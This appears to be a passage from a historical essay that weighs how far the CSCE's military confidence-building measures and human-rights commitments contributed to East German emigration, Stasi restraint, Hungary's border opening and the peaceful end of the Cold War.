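| Inspection | None | On the ground, from the air or both, with no right of refusal |

A government that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The other government had to answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36, even if it disputed the reasons for the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours in the area with their own maps, cameras and binoculars, but they had no right to enter military installations or look inside vehicles. Their government then sent a report to all the participating states.

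The Stockholm Document would have required much earlier notice of Zapad-81 than the Final Act did. Under the Final Act, Moscow should have sent full notice by 14 August 1981, three weeks before the exercise. For an exercise of 100,000 troops in September 1981, the Stockholm Document would have required preliminary notice by 15 November 1979, an entry in the annual calendar by 15 November 1980, and detailed notice by 24 July 1981. Moscow would also have had to invite two observers from each of the other 34 states.

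The date in 1979 matters most because Solidarity did not exist until the following summer, so Moscow could not have arranged an exercise of that size in response without breaking the rules. Moscow could still have held an exercise it had already planned, but one on the calendar for two years would have been a weaker threat.

However, the rules had a large exemption for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops. Governments had to give notice of these only when they started, and had to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek concludes that a government could still use a large "alert" to intimidate a neighbour during a crisis. He also thinks that three inspections a year may have been too few. The limit was the same for every country, so the Soviet Union, with its vast territory west of the Urals, had to accept no more inspections than Luxembourg.

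Neither set of rules covered Able Archer, the November 1983 NATO exercise that most worried Soviet officials in those years. It rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, using headquarters and communications rather than 13,000 troops in the field. Most recent historians doubt that it nearly caused a war, but it shows that counting troops and tanks can miss the activity that alarms the other side.

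### Who decided to accept inspection?

Robert Barry, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, told Congress nine days after the agreement that mandatory inspection was perhaps the most important advance (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 1986). The CSCE deserves much of the credit for that Soviet concession if bargaining in Stockholm produced it, but if Gorbachev had already decided to allow inspections, the conference mainly gave him a place to announce it.

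The decisive argument over on-site inspection took place in Moscow. On 26 June 1986 Gorbachev took the unusual step of inviting Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador to the conference, to a Politburo meeting. Kosaka reports that Gorbachev supported Grinevsky and spoke favourably of inspection, despite opposition from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov as chief of the General Staff. In late August, Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection. Grinevsky's memoir is an important source for the Soviet side of the talks, and he had an obvious interest in recalling that Gorbachev took his side. But Akhromeyev's trip was public, and the announcement carried more weight coming from the head of the armed forces than it would have from a diplomat.

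The bargaining record also suggests that the decision to accept on-site inspection came from the Soviet leadership. The British and West German compromise did not include on-site inspection, so the Soviet Union conceded more than those two governments would have settled for. Barry told the commission that the Soviet delegation had earlier insisted that inspections be accompanied by a permanent consultative body, but then accepted inspections without it. If the Soviet government had been trading inspection for something else, it would probably have held out for that body.

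Gorbachev had already accepted on-site inspection in principle. His January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons included it, and by July American scientists had seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site. These steps committed Moscow to less than the Stockholm agreement, under which it gave 34 governments the right to send inspectors at 36 hours' notice. According to Kosaka, the Soviet military had drafted the January proposal expecting the West to reject it, and the seismometers were a private arrangement.

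The conference contributed a written demand and a deadline. The Madrid mandate had required verifiable measures since 1983, NATO had asked for inspection since the first month of the talks, and Gorbachev had to decide whether to accept it before 19 September 1986. Evangelista explains that reformers could win the argument that summer because they used the Chernobyl accident to overcome objections to the concession. Without the conference, they would probably have had the same argument later, over a different treaty.

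Gorbachev's openness also had limits. Barry complained that Moscow would not even identify the divisions taking part in its exercises, though Western governments had routinely identified theirs since 1975. The inspected country also kept much of the control over inspection flights. NATO had wanted to use aircraft from neutral countries, but the East refused, and West Germany found a deliberately vague formula under which the inspecting and inspected governments would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement". Barry expected that in practice the inspected state would provide the aircraft. A few days before the talks ended, the *New York Times* had reported that Washington was ready to concede the point. Barry thought the leak had hurt his position, but he doubted that he could have won even without it.

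### Did Stockholm set a precedent?

Compliance improved as soon as the new rules took effect. Governments exchanged their first calendars of military exercises for 1987, although the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that several countries, including Romania, Italy and Sweden, had none large enough to announce. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987, and Soviet officers inspected NATO exercises that autumn. Both alliances continued to conduct inspections over the next three years. In October 1989 a British defence minister told Parliament, according to Hansard (1989), that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the agreement. His government had no reason to flatter the Warsaw Pact, but his statement covered years when neither side was trying to hide an attack or frighten a neighbour.

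Kosaka argues that Stockholm prepared the way for inspections under the INF Treaty of 1987 and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990. Stockholm's connection to the INF Treaty is looser than its connection to the CFE Treaty. INF inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched their destruction and kept a permanent presence outside a missile factory in each country, whereas the Stockholm teams could not enter military installations. By the summer of 1987, Moscow was also willing to go further than Washington. The United States had demanded inspections at almost any suspected site, but withdrew the demand after realising that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American plants. Soviet willingness to accept such inspections went beyond following the Stockholm precedent.

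In 1986 Barry had made the more modest claim that the first trial of challenge inspection would help Washington design a system for the "much more demanding task" of monitoring arms reductions. But the first inspection took place barely three months before the signing of the INF Treaty, leaving little time to learn from it. The more plausible effect was on the Soviet General Staff, which could no longer treat the exclusion of foreign inspectors as a fixed principle once its chief had given it up. No document shows that this changed the INF negotiations.

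The connection with the CFE Treaty is much easier to trace. The Vienna follow-up meeting mandated new talks on troops and weapons in Europe, and the 23 members of the two alliances began them in March 1989, within the CSCE framework. According to Darilek, NATO's proposals combined cuts in weapons with measures resembling those agreed at Stockholm, including 42 days' notice before calling up 40,000 or more reservists. The final treaty again limited how many inspections each country had to accept. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, and inspectors could check the numbers at military sites. The CSCE therefore supplied the forum and some of the methods. Moscow's willingness to make the cuts owed more to Gorbachev, who had announced large unilateral cuts three months before the talks began.

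### Do such measures lead politics or follow it?

Some political scientists see the confidence-building measures as an emerging security regime. Robert Jervis defined a security regime in 1982 as a set of rules and norms that lets states hold back because they believe others will do the same. Volker Rittberger, Manfred Efinger and Martin Mendler applied the idea to the CSCE's military measures in 1990. In this view, each exercise that matches its announcement makes the next announcement more credible. Military staffs begin to plan around the calendar of announced exercises, and governments gradually come to expect restraint from one another.

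Marie-France Desjardins was much more sceptical in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), arguing that enthusiasts had oversold the European experience. In her view, governments agree to such measures when their political relations are already improving, and the measures tend to fail in the crises where people most need them.

The dates mostly support Desjardins. Governments adopted the first measures at the height of détente, and Moscow flouted them during the Polish crisis. Governments agreed on stricter measures eighteen months after Gorbachev took office, and compliance was best when war seemed least likely. Western fears of a Soviet attack declined after 1987, but Darilek, who regards the measures as a success, links that decline to Gorbachev's speech of December 1988 and his restraint as communist governments fell, both much stronger signals than an accurate calendar of exercises.

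The negotiations, however, began before relations improved. The Madrid meeting settled the mandate in the same month that a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, and the Stockholm conference opened when East-West relations were close to their worst. NATO presented its proposals in the conference's first week, and Barry said that most of them ended up in the final agreement. If the delegations had waited for better relations, Gorbachev would have had no detailed text to accept in 1986. Desjardins's criticism is therefore more convincing about when such measures take effect than about when to negotiate them.

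Confidence-building measures can also give warning of an attack, so it is unfair to judge them only by whether they stop a determined government. In 1990 the CSCE states replaced the Stockholm rules with the Vienna Document, which lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used a later version to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded thirteen days later. Its silence was the kind of warning Darilek had in mind, though American intelligence had already given Ukraine a more specific one.

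## Which did more, the human-rights commitments or the military measures?

The human-rights commitments did more than the military measures to bring about the changes of 1989. Their effect was greatest in East Germany. But diplomats negotiated the two together, and Moscow might never have accepted the human-rights texts that hurt its allies most if it had not wanted military agreements from the West.

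| | Human-rights commitments | Military measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they affected | Dissidents, political prisoners, and people who wanted to travel or emigrate | Military staffs, and governments that feared an attack |
| How they worked | Citizens cited the texts, foreign governments took up their cases, and officials had to consider the cost of refusing | Notice and inspection made preparations for an attack harder to hide |
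| How soon | Activists used them within a year; most lasting concessions took ten years or more | Little effect before 1987, then good compliance within months |
| Dependence on Gorbachev | Large for prisoner releases and the Vienna text, smaller for the growth of the East German exit movement | Very large |
| Evidence of effects | Strong for activists and the East German security service, weaker for decisions by top leaders | Strong for compliance, weak for any change in what leaders feared or decided |

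The human-rights provisions mattered to anyone who wanted a passport, a much larger group than the officers and few inspectors covered by the military rules. The number of ethnic Germans leaving the Soviet Union rose from under 1,000 in 1986 to more than 47,000 in 1988, and by September 1989 over 160,000 East Germans had applied to leave permanently. Most of these people would have wanted to leave without the CSCE, so the figures show how many had a reason to use its texts, not how many acted because of them. A study of the press in *Freedom and Security*, Hechenblaikner and Brait's collection on the Vienna meeting, reports a similar view from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. When the meeting closed, the newspaper observed that the initials CSCE meant little to most West Europeans, but it expected the new human-rights provisions to interest people in the Warsaw Pact states.

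The military measures depended more on Gorbachev than the human-rights commitments did. The 1975 military rules had failed in the Polish crisis, and his Politburo decided to accept inspection. East Germany's exit movement, by contrast, had already reached a record size by the end of 1983, when Andropov led the Soviet Union.

The human-rights effects are better documented partly because historians could read the Stasi's files in detail after 1990, whereas the Soviet General Staff's records are much less open. Any effect of Stockholm on Soviet officers would therefore be harder to see. The dates are a stronger reason to rank the military measures lower. Stefan Lehne, an Austrian delegate at Vienna, considered the two halves of its outcome equally important. They may have been equal as diplomatic achievements, but the new talks on conventional forces opened only in March 1989 and produced a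 treaty a year after the Berlin Wall opened.

### The trade that began before Gorbachev

Before the CSCE began, analysts in the East German foreign ministry concluded that Western governments wanted "freer movement" of people, ideas and information as a means of ideological subversion. According to Bange and Kieninger's *Negotiating one's own demise?*, East Germany took part anyway because the conference would give it international recognition as the second German state. It got that recognition in 1975 and had little more to gain from the follow-up meetings.

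East German citizens did have something to gain from the human-rights commitments. In 1976 a group in the town of Riesa cited the Final Act in a petition to leave the country. The Act did not promise a general right to emigrate, but states had agreed to treat requests for family reunification and marriage favourably, and people who wanted to leave interpreted it broadly. The authorities responded in 1977 with internal orders to "push back" such applications. That year they also changed the criminal law so that courts could punish people for pointing out that East German practice contradicted the Act.

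Anja Hanisch, in the collection by Peter and Wentker, uses party and security files to trace what happened next. In May 1979 Gromyko told the allied foreign ministers that a mandate for a European disarmament conference was one of their main tasks for the Madrid meeting. His East German colleague, Oskar Fischer, suspected that Moscow would make concessions in Basket III to get it. In July 1980 the allies' deputy foreign ministers agreed to that exchange in Prague, where Anatoly Kovalev suggested shorter deadlines and lower fees for people seeking to join relatives or marry abroad. Fischer warned Erich Honecker, the East German leader, that their country would bear most of the consequences and that applications to leave would rise sharply.

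Washington also linked the two issues. Max Kampelman, who led the American delegation at Madrid, tied his government's acceptance of the Stockholm conference to the release of prominent Soviet dissidents, and Andropov gave him assurances. But Moscow did not release the best-known prisoner, Shcharansky, until February 1986.

The Madrid text had more effect than the assurances. It called on states to decide family applications as quickly as possible, supply the forms and not punish people for applying. It also let people reapply after a refusal. For East Germany this amounted to a right to apply, and officials could no longer dismiss most applications as unlawful. A former East German diplomat recalled that Honecker meant to refuse to sign and that Gromyko had to press him in person. After the signing in September 1983, the party at first printed the document only in the Berlin edition of its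 newspaper.

First-time applications rose from about 2,500 in the second quarter of 1983 to 3,900 in the third and 5,200 in the fourth. By the end of the year there were 30,000 applicants, more than ever before. The Madrid text is a better explanation for the doubling in six months than poor living standards or West German television, which had given people reasons to leave for years. Officials also recorded applicants citing the text. Some applicants pointed to friends whom the authorities had already allowed to leave, so the government probably added to the pressure when it approved several thousand cases to reduce it.

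### What each side wanted in Vienna

The Vienna meeting opened on 4 November 1986, and the next day Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that Moscow host a CSCE conference on humanitarian questions. Western governments suspected propaganda, but they also saw that the Soviet Union wanted something they could withhold. The United States had refused a new human-rights text at Bern that May, partly because the Soviet Union was not keeping its earlier promises. In return for agreeing to a Moscow conference, Western governments asked the Soviet Union to free its political prisoners, settle long-refused emigration cases, stop jamming foreign radio and write its reforms into law. They also insisted that foreign journalists and activists have the same access in Moscow as at other CSCE meetings.

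The Warsaw Pact wanted talks on conventional forces, and Western governments would not approve these without progress on human rights. NATO also caused some of the delay. Its members argued until July 1987 about their own military proposal, and the Warsaw Pact delegations used this to justify their own slowness on human rights. Among the neutral countries, Sweden, Finland and Yugoslavia wanted to join the talks and Switzerland refused, but they eventually agreed to leave the talks to the two alliances. The planned closing date, 31 July 1987, passed before the delegates had agreed on a single sentence.

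In April 1988 Rudolf Torovsky, the head of the Austrian delegation, thought the military negotiations were the most promising and was disappointed by progress elsewhere. He thought Gorbachev's reforms had so far brought only marginal improvements in how the state treated individuals. His assessment weakens any claim that Moscow's wish for military talks was enough to produce human-rights concessions, because the talks had been within reach for months. The breakthrough came that summer, and Walter Süß, also in the collection by Peter and Wentker, attributes it largely to changes in Moscow, where reformers had gained more control over decisions and were less willing to defer to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania.

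The mandate for the conventional-force talks called for removing imbalances that threatened stability and, as a priority, the capacity for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. It covered land-based forces from the Atlantic to the Urals but excluded nuclear weapons and navies. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery than NATO, so the East would have to make most of the cuts. NATO therefore wanted these talks too, which made them a weaker bargaining chip than the Moscow conference.

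### What the states promised in January 1989

The concluding document declared that everyone was free to leave any country, "including his own", and to return to it. States could still restrict travel, for instance on grounds of national security, but only as an exception and in keeping with international law. The Final Act had contained nothing so broad. The document's other main provisions made this promise harder to evade:

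- A government that refused a request based on CSCE commitments had to give the applicant its reasons promptly and in writing.
- Citizens had the right to monitor their government's compliance and to join with others to do so, which was what the KGB had told Orlov in 1976 he could not do.
- Governments had to bring their laws and practice into line with their CSCE commitments.
- Any participating state could question another about a human-rights case, request a meeting about it, inform the other states and raise it at later conferences.

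The last procedure gave no one the power to overrule a government, but governments that had agreed to answer questions about a prisoner could no longer easily dismiss those questions as interference in their internal affairs.

The participating states scheduled three human-rights conferences, for Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991. Putting Moscow last let Western governments see how the Soviet Union behaved before they decided whether to attend. Washington accepted the Moscow conference in the first days of January 1989. By then the Soviet authorities had released nearly all the prisoners convicted under the articles on anti-Soviet speech, emigration had risen steeply, and the authorities had stopped jamming Radio Liberty a few weeks earlier. The timing suggests that the conference gave the Soviet government a reason to finish reforms it had already begun, although it also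 wanted good relations with the incoming Bush administration.

East Germany could still have blocked the document, since the CSCE worked by consensus. Its diplomats objected most strongly to the clause on citizens who monitored compliance. They told Moscow that such groups would destabilise East Germany and force its government to become more repressive, which would provoke protests in the West. Soviet officials responded with "complete incomprehension", according to an East German note. On 5 January 1989 Yuri Kashlev, the head of the Soviet delegation, went to East Berlin to persuade Honecker. East Germany signed because it feared being the only state to refuse, but it privately told Moscow that it would not carry out the clause. Romania also signed but announced that it would ignore the humanitarian provisions.

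### Did Moscow sell out its allies?

The historian Oliver Bange argues that Soviet leaders under Gorbachev traded human-rights concessions for military security. According to Pap's summary of his argument, the Stasi saw this as a "sell-out" that made communist societies less secure in order to make Soviet armed forces more secure. East German records from early 1989 contain similar complaints. On 24 January the party leadership noted that the capitalist states had largely got their human-rights proposals through, helped by divisions within the Warsaw Pact. A week later Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained that Moscow had made concessions too readily.

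The idea of a trade fits Madrid, under Brezhnev and Andropov, at least as well as it fits Vienna. Hanisch's records show Soviet officials openly planning such a trade in 1980. By 1988 Soviet motives were more mixed. Süß thinks the reformers probably wanted some of the human-rights concessions for their own sake. Gorbachev announced his cut of half a million troops before the Vienna document was complete and asked for nothing in return, which is hard to explain if he was making political concessions to obtain a military bargain.

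The human-rights commitments and the military measures complemented each other in the negotiations. Each side had something the other wanted, so both had reasons to keep negotiating when relations were bad. Because all the subjects went into a single document, East Germany could not veto the clause it feared without also vetoing the military talks that Moscow wanted. The Soviet government of 1983 needed an inducement like those talks to accept human-rights commitments.

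The human-rights commitments and the military measures were more separate in their effects than in their negotiation. The right to reapply for an exit permit was useful to East Germans who wanted to emigrate but did not reassure NATO generals, and advance notice of military exercises did not help the would-be emigrants. The military negotiations mattered to the East German exit movement mainly because they helped secure the Madrid and Vienna texts.

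### How far Vienna restricted the Stasi

East Germany began to adjust before it signed. In November 1988, when the travel clause was already clear, the government published rules for visits abroad. It had quietly been approving many more trips, and visits to the West by people below pension age had risen from 66,000 in 1985 to 1.2 million in 1988. At the Stasi's insistence, the published rules were narrower than this practice. Police now told people who had travelled the year before that they could not even apply. Their protests wore down the local police so much that the interior minister asked the party leadership for help. Honecker ordered that as many people be allowed to travel in 1989 as in 1988, and a revised regulation restored the earlier practice.

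The commitments also affected criminal investigations. In February 1989 Mielke told his senior officers to avoid arrests in politically sensitive cases where they could. The head of his investigation department, General Fister, said Vienna had in effect created an international body to supervise human rights. The Stasi had often arrested people who kept applying to emigrate, let a court imprison them and then released them to West Germany for payment. In a March paper on the consequences of the Vienna document, the department concluded that this method was now restricted and in some cases no longer possible.

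In 1988 the Stasi opened 1,291 criminal investigations against people trying to force permission to leave. In the first eight months of 1989 it handled 145, 84 per cent fewer than in the same months a year earlier. This is the best evidence that a CSCE text restrained a communist security service. Stasi officers disliked the Vienna document, but when writing to one another they cited it as their reason for restraint, and the number of cases then fell.

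Vienna's influence on the border guards is less certain. In February 1989, less than three weeks after Oskar Fischer had signed the document, guards shot dead Chris Gueffroy as he tried to cross the Berlin Wall. The killing caused an outcry abroad. By early April Honecker had told Egon Krenz, the party secretary for security, that it was wrong to use firearms "in the present political situation". New orders allowed guards to shoot only when someone's life was in danger or to stop a deserter. Around 400 people then escaped directly across the East German border before the autumn, and guards shot none of them dead. The Vienna promise made such a killing more embarrassing, but Honecker also needed West German money and goodwill.

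Süß gives three reasons why the Stasi had less freedom to act: East Germany's growing dependence on West Germany, the change of course in Moscow and the Vienna commitments. The commitments would probably have had much less force without the economic dependence. Romania, which had nearly paid off its debts, signed the same text, but its security service carried on as before.

Fewer arrests did not make East Germans more willing to stay. The government nearly tripled the number of exit permits it granted in 1989, but about 75,000 people were still waiting for an answer in late summer. By then many others had found a way to leave without a permit.

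### Why Hungary opened its border

Hungary began to dismantle the electronic fence on its Austrian border on 2 May 1989, for reasons that had little to do with East Germans. The alarm system was worn out, animals kept setting it off, and replacement parts would have cost hard currency. Hungarians had been able to get passports for the West since January 1988, so their government was paying for a fence to stop other countries' citizens from leaving. Prime Minister Miklós Németh told Gorbachev of the plan in March, and Gorbachev did not object.

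Even after Hungary removed the fence, its guards kept stopping East Germans through the summer, because a 1969 agreement obliged Hungary not to let them travel on to the West. On 19 August several hundred crossed into Austria during a picnic at the border near Sopron, and the guards did not stop them. Two days later an East German architect died when a guard's gun went off in a struggle. By then thousands of East Germans in Hungary were refusing to go home.

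On the night of 10–11 September, the Hungarian government suspended the relevant part of the 1969 agreement and let the East Germans leave. More than 25,000 had crossed into Austria by the end of the month. Hungarian officials justified the decision by citing their international human-rights obligations, including their CSCE commitments. The argument was awkward for East Germany to answer because eight months earlier it had signed the same promise to let people leave their own country.

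Hungary had other motives. Thousands of ethnic Hungarians had fled Romania, and in March Hungary had joined the United Nations refugee convention, partly to avoid having to send them back. That made it harder to justify returning East Germans by force. Hungary also owed large sums to Western creditors. Németh had met Chancellor Kohl in secret on 25 August, and West German governments soon offered credits worth about a billion marks. Németh has always denied making the decision in return for money, and no document proves a direct exchange, but he knew which choice Bonn preferred. His party also expected to face free elections and had little to gain by stopping East Germans from leaving.

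With all these motives, the Hungarian government might well have opened the border without the Vienna document. The CSCE was at most an enabling cause here. It gave Hungary a respectable reason to break an agreement with an ally that had accepted that reason in writing.

### From exit applications to the Wall

Hanisch's files show that people who applied to leave East Germany relied on CSCE commitments, and the files Süß uses show that Stasi investigators held back because of those commitments. Neither finding covers the people who left through Hungary, most of whom needed an open border more than a legal argument.

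The two groups nevertheless put pressure on the same policy. In October East Germany closed its border with Czechoslovakia to stop people reaching the West German embassy in Prague. It reopened the border on 1 November, and within days tens of thousands were leaving for West Germany through Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovak leaders demanded that East Germany deal with the problem itself. On the morning of 9 November four officials, two from the interior ministry and two from the Stasi, met to draft a rule on permanent emigration. They thought it absurd to let people leave forever but not visit the West and return, so they extended the rule to private trips. That evening the party's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, announced the rule on television and mistakenly said it took effect immediately.

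Schabowski's announcement was accidental, but the leadership had already decided to let people out. The interior-ministry officials who drafted the rule came from the two departments that Mielke had warned in 1983 to expect a surge of applications to leave after Madrid. They had spent the next six years trying to contain it. If Hungary had kept its border closed and Moscow had insisted on order, they could probably have kept refusing most applicants for some time.

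## Did the CSCE make the end of the Cold War more peaceful?

Nobody fired on the crowds at the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, and more than 300,000 Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. The most modest thesis about the CSCE is that it helped make this kind of restraint possible. Andreas Wenger and Vojtech Mastny set it out in the opening chapter of *Origins of the European Security System* (Wenger, Mastny and Nuenlist, 2008). They accept that communism collapsed because its economies failed and its citizens rejected its repression, but they argue that nothing guaranteed a peaceful collapse and that the Final Act set off developments that helped make one possible.

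The thesis is that the CSCE was an enabling cause of the Cold War's peaceful end. If so, we should find moments when a leader could have used force or blocked a settlement, but a CSCE commitment made the peaceful choice easier.

Morgan argues in *The Final Act* (2018), as quoted in Bloed's *Michael Cotey Morgan, The Final Act*, that the Helsinki Final Act was meant to cement the status quo but instead "established the rules for revising it". His examples include German unification and the right of states to choose their alliances. Bloed notes with approval that Morgan does not credit the Final Act with ending the Cold War. The publisher of Morgan's book calls the Final Act a "blueprint" for ending it. That is too strong, because the Final Act set out how frontiers could change but did not recommend changing any.

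### Why Soviet troops stayed in barracks

In *Heresy from Lesser Voices*, a review of Morgan's book, Preston argues that crushing dissent after 1975 would have meant destroying the Helsinki system, and that this political constraint was as powerful as a legal one. Events in the early 1980s contradict him. The Madrid meeting ended in an agreement even though the KGB had broken up the Helsinki groups and Poland had interned thousands of people.

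By 1989 Soviet leaders had other reasons for restraint. In *The Logic of 1989*, Savranskaya finds no sign in Politburo notes, advisers' memoranda or the memoirs of Gorbachev's allies and opponents that anyone at the top ever proposed using force against the East European opposition. On 3 July 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would no longer work, and his colleagues rarely challenged so firm a statement from a general secretary. In October 1988 his adviser Georgy Shakhnazarov warned that Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and East Germany could all go bankrupt at the same time, and advised ruling out force completely. Gorbachev used Shakhnazarov's text when he spoke to the Politburo.

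In February 1989, a Moscow research institute set out the reasons not to intervene. Intervention would end Gorbachev's reforms, the Soviet Union would lose the world's trust, and the allied governments would still fall. These arguments are about consequences, and they would have applied even without the Helsinki Final Act. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze later argued on principle that using force would have meant sacrificing freedom of choice, non-interference and the common European home. The Final Act includes non-interference, but so does the United Nations Charter.

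The CSCE more plausibly influenced Gorbachev through his idea of a common European home. He hoped that the CSCE would gradually take over the security functions of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and in October 1989 Shakhnazarov proposed dissolving both alliances by the end of the century. Savranskaya argues that a leader who wanted to join such a Europe could hardly send tanks into part of it. This hope probably reinforced Gorbachev's decision not to use force but didn't produce it, since he had ruled out force in 1986, when his talk of a common home was still mostly propaganda.

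Some of the calm came from fear of Soviet force. The memoranda of February 1989 also advised Moscow to stay vague about what it would do, to avoid encouraging its opponents. Polish and Hungarian opposition leaders remembered the earlier invasions, moved cautiously and repeatedly promised to stay in the Warsaw Pact. Savranskaya thinks this caution probably produced the best course of events the East Europeans could have had.

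Soviet restraint still left allied governments free to use their own police and soldiers. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled a large force. Local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and the police let the march go ahead. Zelikow and Rice, who worked on President Bush's National Security Council staff, count the East German decision against a "Chinese solution" among thirteen turning points on the way to unification. The Vienna commitments had already made the Stasi more reluctant to arrest people, but that night the size of the crowd and the absence of Soviet help probably mattered more.

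### German unification and the right to choose an alliance

West Germany had insisted that the Final Act allow frontiers to be changed peacefully, because it did not want to sign away the possibility of unification. In *Helsinki 1975 and the Transformation of Europe*, Bange and Niedhart describe the result as a balance between recognising existing frontiers and providing for their peaceful change. Governments could therefore cite the Final Act both to defend existing frontiers and to support changing them. At Malta in December 1989, Bush reassured Gorbachev that he remembered what it said about inviolable frontiers. Six months later, he cited it to support a united Germany's right to join NATO.

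By then East German voters had chosen parties that wanted rapid unification, and the main dispute was whether a united Germany would belong to NATO. On 15 May 1990 six senior Soviet officials wrote that German membership would be "politically and psychologically unacceptable". The Politburo made this part of Gorbachev's instructions for his summit with Bush, according to the National Security Archive (2020). After meeting Kohl that month, Bush said that the Final Act entitled Germany to choose its own alliances, according to remarks published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

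The two presidents discussed the question at the White House on 31 May. Gorbachev wanted Germany to have "two anchors", one in each alliance. After Bush invoked Helsinki, Gorbachev himself proposed saying that the German people had the right to choose, and then confirmed it. This went well beyond his instructions and angered members of his own delegation, including Marshal Akhromeyev and Valentin Falin, the party's leading expert on Germany. According to the transcript from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, Bush acknowledged at the closing news conference that they still disagreed about NATO, but said they fully agreed that membership was, "in accordance with the Helsinki Final Act, a matter for the Germans to decide".

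Some later accounts treat this exchange as the moment when Gorbachev gave way. The National Security Archive disagrees, because he had essentially conceded the same principle to Kohl in February. On 1 June, Bush told Kohl by phone that Gorbachev kept returning to the "screwy idea" of membership in both alliances, according to a record the Archive has published. The Los Angeles Times' *Summit Scorecard* (1990) reported only signs of a possible future accommodation.

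Gorbachev accepted a united Germany's NATO membership in July, when Kohl offered substantial aid and support for Soviet troops during a withdrawal over several years. Germany eventually agreed to pay 12 billion marks and lend another 3 billion without interest. In *Roundtable 12-4 on To Build a Better World* (Jervis, 2021), the political scientist James Goldgeier also stresses American power, which he thinks kept Bonn in line and prevented Moscow from upsetting the settlement.

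The Final Act gave Gorbachev the principle that Germans should choose for themselves, which he could accept before he accepted its consequences. Once he had agreed to the principle, and with Kohl's intentions well known, a Soviet veto was harder to justify. But he still had troops in East Germany and legal rights left over from the war, and he gave these up only after Kohl had offered him something in return.

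### What the Charter of Paris settled

Gorbachev wanted a new European order in place before Germany united, so at the end of November 1989 he proposed bringing the next CSCE summit forward to the following autumn. President Mitterrand of France also wanted European integration to come first. But when the leaders met in Paris on 19 November 1990, Germany had been united for almost seven weeks, and they had already settled most of the urgent questions elsewhere.

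| Question | Where governments settled it |
|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Czechoslovakia and Hungary | Bilateral agreements, February and March 1990 |
| Terms of the merger between the two German states | Treaties between Bonn and East Berlin, after the East German election of March 1990 |
| Germany's frontiers, the end of the wartime allies' rights, and limits on German forces | Two-plus-Four treaty among the two German states and the four allies, September 1990 |
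| Payment for the Soviet withdrawal from East Germany | Talks between Kohl and Gorbachev, July to September 1990 |
| Tanks and artillery across Europe | CFE Treaty, which the alliances signed at the Paris summit |
| Common political principles and permanent CSCE institutions | Charter of Paris, November 1990 |

The Charter committed all participating states, including the Soviet Union, to democracy as their only system of government. It confirmed their freedom to choose their security arrangements and created a secretariat, an office to support free elections and a centre for preventing conflicts. It welcomed the German settlement but did not set its terms.

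The promise of a stronger CSCE had nevertheless been part of the bargaining. A memorandum to Bush before the Washington summit, also published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, lists a larger role for the CSCE among the proposals his government had made to Moscow while insisting on Germany's right to stay in NATO. Secretary of State James Baker told Gorbachev in May that a pan-European security structure was a wonderful dream but "only a dream", whereas NATO existed. Days after the summit, the CIA concluded that Moscow had no concrete plan for such a structure, and that German membership in NATO would probably pre-empt one. The CSCE made the settlement easier for Gorbachev to accept partly because he expected more from it than Western governments intended to give.

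### Where governments used force

China had made no CSCE commitments when its army crushed the Beijing protests in June 1989. This fits the idea that Helsinki made Europe more peaceful, but China's leaders also had an obedient army and had never relied on foreign troops to stay in power. East Germany's leaders did not think their own commitments ruled out a similar crackdown. Their parliament endorsed China's within days, less than five months after the Vienna meeting closed, and Egon Krenz visited Beijing shortly before the Leipzig march.

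Romania had signed the Final Act and the Vienna document, yet about 1,100 people died in its revolution. Most of them died after Ceaușescu fled on 22 December, when it was often unclear who was shooting at whom. The crisis was also an unusually good test of Soviet restraint, because on 24 December Washington told Moscow it would not object if Soviet forces intervened to help Ceaușescu's opponents. Ivan Aboimov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, rejected the idea. American troops had invaded Panama four days earlier, and he told Ambassador Matlock that Moscow was leaving the Brezhnev Doctrine to the United States. Soviet leaders refused to intervene even when they had no Western sanctions to fear, so they seem to have accepted non-intervention as a rule. We can't tell from this whether the rule came from Helsinki or from Gorbachev's own ideas about freedom of choice.

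The violence in the Baltic republics is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because the leader and the commitments were the same as in the peaceful cases. The killings in Vilnius in January 1991 came less than eight weeks after Gorbachev signed the Charter of Paris. Historians dispute how far he approved the attack in advance. Soviet troops had already killed 19 people in Tbilisi in April 1989 and more than a hundred in Baku in January 1990. Gorbachev told the Politburo in May 1989 that force was out of the question, "especially against our own people", but his government used it only against people it regarded as Soviet citizens.

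The Final Act might explain part of this difference, since its rules on force and intervention apply between states. A simpler explanation is that Gorbachev was willing to lose Eastern Europe but not the Soviet Union. Savranskaya observes that even Marshal Yazov, his hawkish defence minister, opposed using force beyond Soviet borders as late as 1990. The CSCE could do little for Lithuania because it worked by consensus, which gave Moscow a veto. Moscow had even got the Baltic foreign ministers removed from the Paris summit, where they were guests of the French government.

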